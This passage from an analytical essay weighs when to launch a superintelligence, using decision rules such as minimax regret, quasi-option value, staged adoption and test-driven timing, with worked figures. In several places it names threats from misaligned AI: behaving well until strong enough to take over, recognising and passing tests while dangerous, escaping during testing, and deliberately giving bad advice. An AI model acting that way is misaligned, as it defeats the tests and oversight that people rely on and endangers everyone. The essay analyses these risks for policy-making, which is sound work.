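Waiting gives 1,099 years if the AI is safe because, at Bostrom's death rate, about 22% of people would die before the launch.

Never launching is a dominated option, because waiting is just as good if the AI is deadly and much better if it is safe. Almost everyone who studies decisions agrees on discarding dominated options, which leaves launching now and waiting. Maximin rules out launching now, because its worst case is immediate death. Minimax regret favours launching now, because each person loses 40 years of life by launching if the AI is deadly, but an average of 301 years by waiting if it is safe.

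If p is the chance that the AI is deadly, launching now has the higher expected value for people now alive when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > (1 − p) × 1,099 + p × 40

which is true for any risk below about 88%. With two options and two cases, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% chance of each case. Here it favours launching because 50% is below 88%. Someone who adopts the rule because they refuse to guess the risk therefore ends up acting as if they had guessed 50%. Maximin is equivalent to being certain that the AI is deadly.

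The choice under minimax regret also depends on whose lives are counted. Suppose that whenever humanity survives, its future is worth F further years of life for each person now alive. Launching a deadly AI would then mean a loss of 40 + F years per person, while the loss from waiting would still be at most 301. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting if F is more than 261. For 8.2 billion people, 261 years each is about 21 billion lives of a century, or fewer than three future lives for every person now alive.

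### What the table leaves out

In the table, a deadly AI is still deadly after ten years of research. If research had even a one-in-four chance of making it safe, waiting would give an average of 305 years in the deadly case. Launching now would then have the greater maximum regret, and it would have the higher expected value only if the risk were below about 50%. The table also uses a death rate that is too high for the next ten years. At 1% a year, waiting would give 1,276 years if the AI is safe. Minimax regret would still favour launching now, but an F of only 84 would reverse the result.

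A launch could also turn out worse than death. If a failure were worse than death by more than the value of 261 years of good life, minimax regret would favour waiting even if only people now alive counted.

Other omissions make waiting look better than it is. Ten years of research might not reveal whether the AI is safe, a rival might launch its own in the meantime, or the pause might never end. Including a permanent pause among the possible cases, however unlikely, raises the greatest regret of waiting to 1,360 years.

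This is a general weakness of both rules. Without probabilities, a far-fetched case counts as much as a likely one, so the choice depends heavily on which cases are listed. Dominitz and Manski want a realistic list, which leaves out possibilities that credible evidence rules out but keeps those that people exclude only through overconfidence. They admit that this still leaves the problem of defining "realistic" and "credible".

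Gulko and Leung (2018) explain in *Maximin Safety* that minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a fourth option were to spend the money on conventional medicine instead, which would give everyone 400 years whether or not the AI is safe. Its greatest regret would be 1,000 years, so the rule would not pick it. But if the AI is deadly, the best choice would now give 400 years instead of 40. The greatest regret would rise to 400 years for launching now and to 360 for waiting, so the rule would switch from launching to waiting. Expected value, by contrast, ranks launching and waiting the same way at any given probability, whatever other options are available.

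People's actual choices can be even more sensitive to the alternatives. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When another group could also choose an ugly pen, 46% took the good one. Similarly, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence might make a ten-year pause look more attractive, even to people who would never vote for the ban.

### The value of finding out first

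People can still launch a superintelligence after waiting, but they may be unable to undo a launch. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this kind of choice for projects that permanently change the environment. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible step.

Suppose a dam would earn £10 million in its first year and then, with equal probability, either earn another £100 million or cause £60 million of damage. People will know which by the end of the first year. Building now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60, or £30 million. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 100, or £50 million, because people who wait can cancel the dam if the news is bad. Someone who forgot about the coming information would value waiting at only £20 million and would build now. The £30 million difference between the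 two values of waiting is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversible projects can still be worth starting at once. If the dam brought in £40 million in its first year, building now would be worth £60 million, and waiting would be a mistake.

For superintelligence, the value of learning whether the AI is deadly depends on whose lives count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is. If people waited ten years and then launched without having learned anything, they would have an average of 554 years of life. If they launched only when the AI was safe, they would have 570. The gain is only 16 years because cancelling a deadly launch saves each person only about 31 years, and the launch would be deadly only half the time. But if humanity's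 future is worth another 261 years per person, the value of the information rises to 146 years.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish facts that people can learn while they wait from facts that they can learn only by going ahead. Biologists can study the plants in a valley before anyone floods it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. The argument for going at least part of the way is stronger in the second case.

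Researchers can learn about superintelligence by studying weaker models while they wait, but some faults may appear only in a system as capable as the one they intend to launch. This is why Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing. But a superintelligence might escape during testing, so how far developers should go before pausing depends on how much they can learn from a system that is still too weak to escape.

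### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a technology that can spread from one sector of the economy to another. In its model, the new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful.

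Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, there is a 10% chance of disaster each year, and a sector that has adopted it has a 20% chance of being unable to switch back. The chance of being trapped this year is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. A sector should adopt the technology only if this year's gain is more than 1% of what it would lose by being trapped. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 11%, and the required gain falls to about 0.22% of the loss.

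The best policy is therefore to start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe, even though the planner in the model maximises expected value and has no special aversion to risk. A technology that brings faster growth can call for slower adoption, because its potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies in the future. The journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to cases where the potential damage is large.

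Companies tend to adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The paper suggests that governments might keep it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. For example, a hospital could use an AI to read scans before an army used one to control weapons.

The model fits ordinary AI better than superintelligence. It assumes that a disaster leaves people able to respond, and that some sectors can go back to the old technology. It also counts years without a disaster as evidence of safety, but a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Twenty years without a disaster would then be much weaker evidence.

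### Letting test results set the date

In his timing models, Bostrom mostly assumes that people know the risk at the start, but in one version they do not. In that version, when AGI first exists, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test, so a pass is encouraging but far from conclusive.

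The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the time of the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, while a failure raises it to about 64%. After two passes, the estimate is about 13%, compared with 32% from safety work alone.

The best plan in this model is to choose the launch date in response to test results rather than fix it in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that they would typically launch within a year or two unless the initial risk was high. Testing always improves the expected result, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive.

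The tests also become less frequent. If safety work advances as in the earlier example, very rapidly for the first few months and then much more slowly, the first two tests would take place within about seven months, but the fourth would be about six years after AGI first existed.

The model has two more serious weaknesses. It gives the seven levels of risk equal probabilities, which treats deep uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who thought the higher levels were more likely would need to see the system pass more tests before launching it. The model also assumes that a dangerous system is likely to fail each new test, but an AI that could recognise tests might pass them all. Bostrom notes that the value of testing also depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A company that had spent billions on a system might find a reason to ignore a failure, or to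 repeat the test until the system passed.

### Precaution in both directions

Under the precautionary principle, people should favour safe options over those that could bring unpleasant surprises. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, quote a defence of it by Simon Grant and John Quiggin. Grant and Quiggin argue that if one option is well understood, the other depends heavily on things nobody has thought of, and most surprises are bad, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the second option.

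Dominitz and Manski propose including this in the calculation by adding a catch-all case for everything people have failed to imagine. They give each case a weight between 0 and 1 according to how seriously they take it. These weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Suppose the safe and deadly cases in the table each have a weight of 1 and the catch-all case has a weight of 0.2. If, in the catch-all case, launching could lead to up to 2,000 fewer years of life per person than waiting, its weighted regret there is 0.2 × 2,000, or 400. That is more than the 301 for waiting, so people should wait. With a weight of 0.1, the figure is 200, and they should launch.

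The calculation makes the disagreement clearer but can't resolve it, because people would have to say how bad an outcome could be without knowing what the outcome would be.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid inaction too. Launching a superintelligence might kill everyone, but without one, humanity might fall victim to an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence could have prevented. A principle that forbids anything with a chance of catastrophe would forbid both launching and not launching. This is Bostrom's point that there is no risk-free baseline.

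Grant and Quiggin's version can survive this objection because it compares how well people understand the two options. Ageing and disease kill about 62 million people a year, but doctors know a lot about both, and humanity has always survived them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. This difference favours waiting a few years, but it is a weaker argument for a century-long ban, because nobody knows what a world that had to police computer chips for that long would be like.

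Another possible reason to wait is that humanity can still launch superintelligence later, provided that the pause doesn't become permanent. But the 170,000 people who die each day would not be alive for a later launch.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Expected value has a different problem when the stakes are extremely large, because a tiny chance of success can then outweigh an enormous loss. If the Virgo Supercluster held 10²³ people at once, as Bostrom estimated it could, and their civilisation lasted a billion years, there would be 10³⁰ lives of a century each. An action with a one in 10²⁰ chance of securing that future would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, it could be worth sacrificing everyone on Earth for a chance far too small for anyone to measure.

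Philosophers call such arguments Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. They can support either side of the debate. A pause might have a one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction, but it might also have a one in 10²⁰ chance of causing it, for instance through a war that a superintelligence would have prevented. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so the sum depends on a guess about the difference.

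Infinite values are an even worse problem. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite both with and without AGI if we count stranger possibilities, which he leaves out of the paper. Any chance of an infinite life, however small, makes the expected lifespan infinite, so we could no longer use expected value to choose between the options.

A simple remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But people can divide a risk until each part falls below the threshold. A risk of one in a million a year is only about one in nine billion an hour, so someone who decided every hour whether to continue would always ignore it. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to a whole policy, and people would have to agree where one policy ends and the next begins.

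Another remedy is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If the future could never count for more than 1,000 times as much as everyone now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of securing it would be worth at most 8.2 million present lives, which is still a lot but would not outweigh everything else. But once the future was near the limit, saving another trillion people would count for almost nothing.

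Most of the case for taking AI risk seriously does not depend on tiny probabilities. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance of extremely bad effects, which is higher than the chance of many events people insure against. Pascalian reasoning becomes a problem when someone accepts that a policy will almost certainly make no difference but still defends it solely because the future could be so large.

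Remote possibilities can still determine the choice under decision rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin would reject a pause if there were any possibility that it would lead to a tyranny worse than extinction. Minimax regret is similarly sensitive to remote chances of enormous benefits. If a safe superintelligence might let people live for a million years, the greatest regret of waiting ten years would rise from 301 years to about 220,000.

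### Policies that do tolerably well under many models

People can look for a policy that does tolerably well under many models, rather than the best policy under one. Dominitz and Manski describe studies that did this for climate policy. Climate scientists disagree about which model is right, so the studies took six prominent ones and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. This method can still fail, because all six models could be wrong.

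The same approach works for the launch date. The next table shows the average remaining life of people now alive for four possible starting risks, using Bostrom's basic model with research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year. In the last policy, people spend a year finding out the true risk and then launch at the model's optimal time.

| Policy | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% | Greatest regret |
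|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,330 | 1,120 | 700 | 140 | 656 |
| Launch after 10 years | 1,080 | 1,023 | 909 | 757 | 250 |
| Launch after 20 years | 860 | 844 | 813 | 772 | 470 |
| Learn the risk in a year, then decide | 1,305 | 1,121 | 910 | 796 | 25 |

Of the three fixed dates, waiting ten years is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know the risk. It is never a disaster, but it means losing 250 years of life per person if the starting risk was only 5%. The flexible policy does much better. Under it, people would launch after one year if the starting risk was 5% or 20%, after about nine years if it was 50%, and after about 15 if it was 90%.

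Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk accurately in a year, so the last row shows how valuable such a measurement would be if it were possible. The table also varies only one assumption. A fuller comparison would include slower safety research, a rival close behind and the interests of future generations, which would favour a later launch in every column.

Policies that work well across different models tend to be ones that can be changed later. Developers can introduce a system gradually, starting where mistakes are easiest to correct, and keep the ability to withdraw it. During a pause, governments can keep safety researchers at work and write down in advance what evidence would end or extend the pause. Such conditions would make it harder to launch early under commercial pressure or to postpone a safe launch forever.

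These policies also include measures that help whichever model is right. Better medicine saves lives even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and it means fewer people would die while waiting for one. If it halved Bostrom's death rate before the launch, the greatest regret of a ten-year wait would fall from 301 years to about 155. Vaccines and early warning systems for new diseases would protect people from both natural pandemics and biological weapons made with AI. Research into reliable tests is useful at almost any level of risk, because such tests would let people go faster if the AI is safe and stop if it isn't.

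Governments might ask AI models to help them choose. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that powerful organisations want to use language models for such decisions without knowing how well the models reason about uncertain futures. The models have become far more capable since then, but like people, they have no record of past superintelligences to learn from. Dominitz and Manski accept that a future AI might discover a better way to decide under uncertainty. People would still need a reason to trust its advice on whether to launch a more powerful AI, and a misaligned model could give bad advice on purpose.

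Even a flexible policy fails under some models. If research makes no progress and tests reveal nothing, people die during the delay and nobody is safer. If a deceptive AI passes every test, the policy leads people to launch it. If a rival will launch within months anyway, a careful developer can follow the policy and still have no influence over the outcome, unless it can persuade the rival to wait too.
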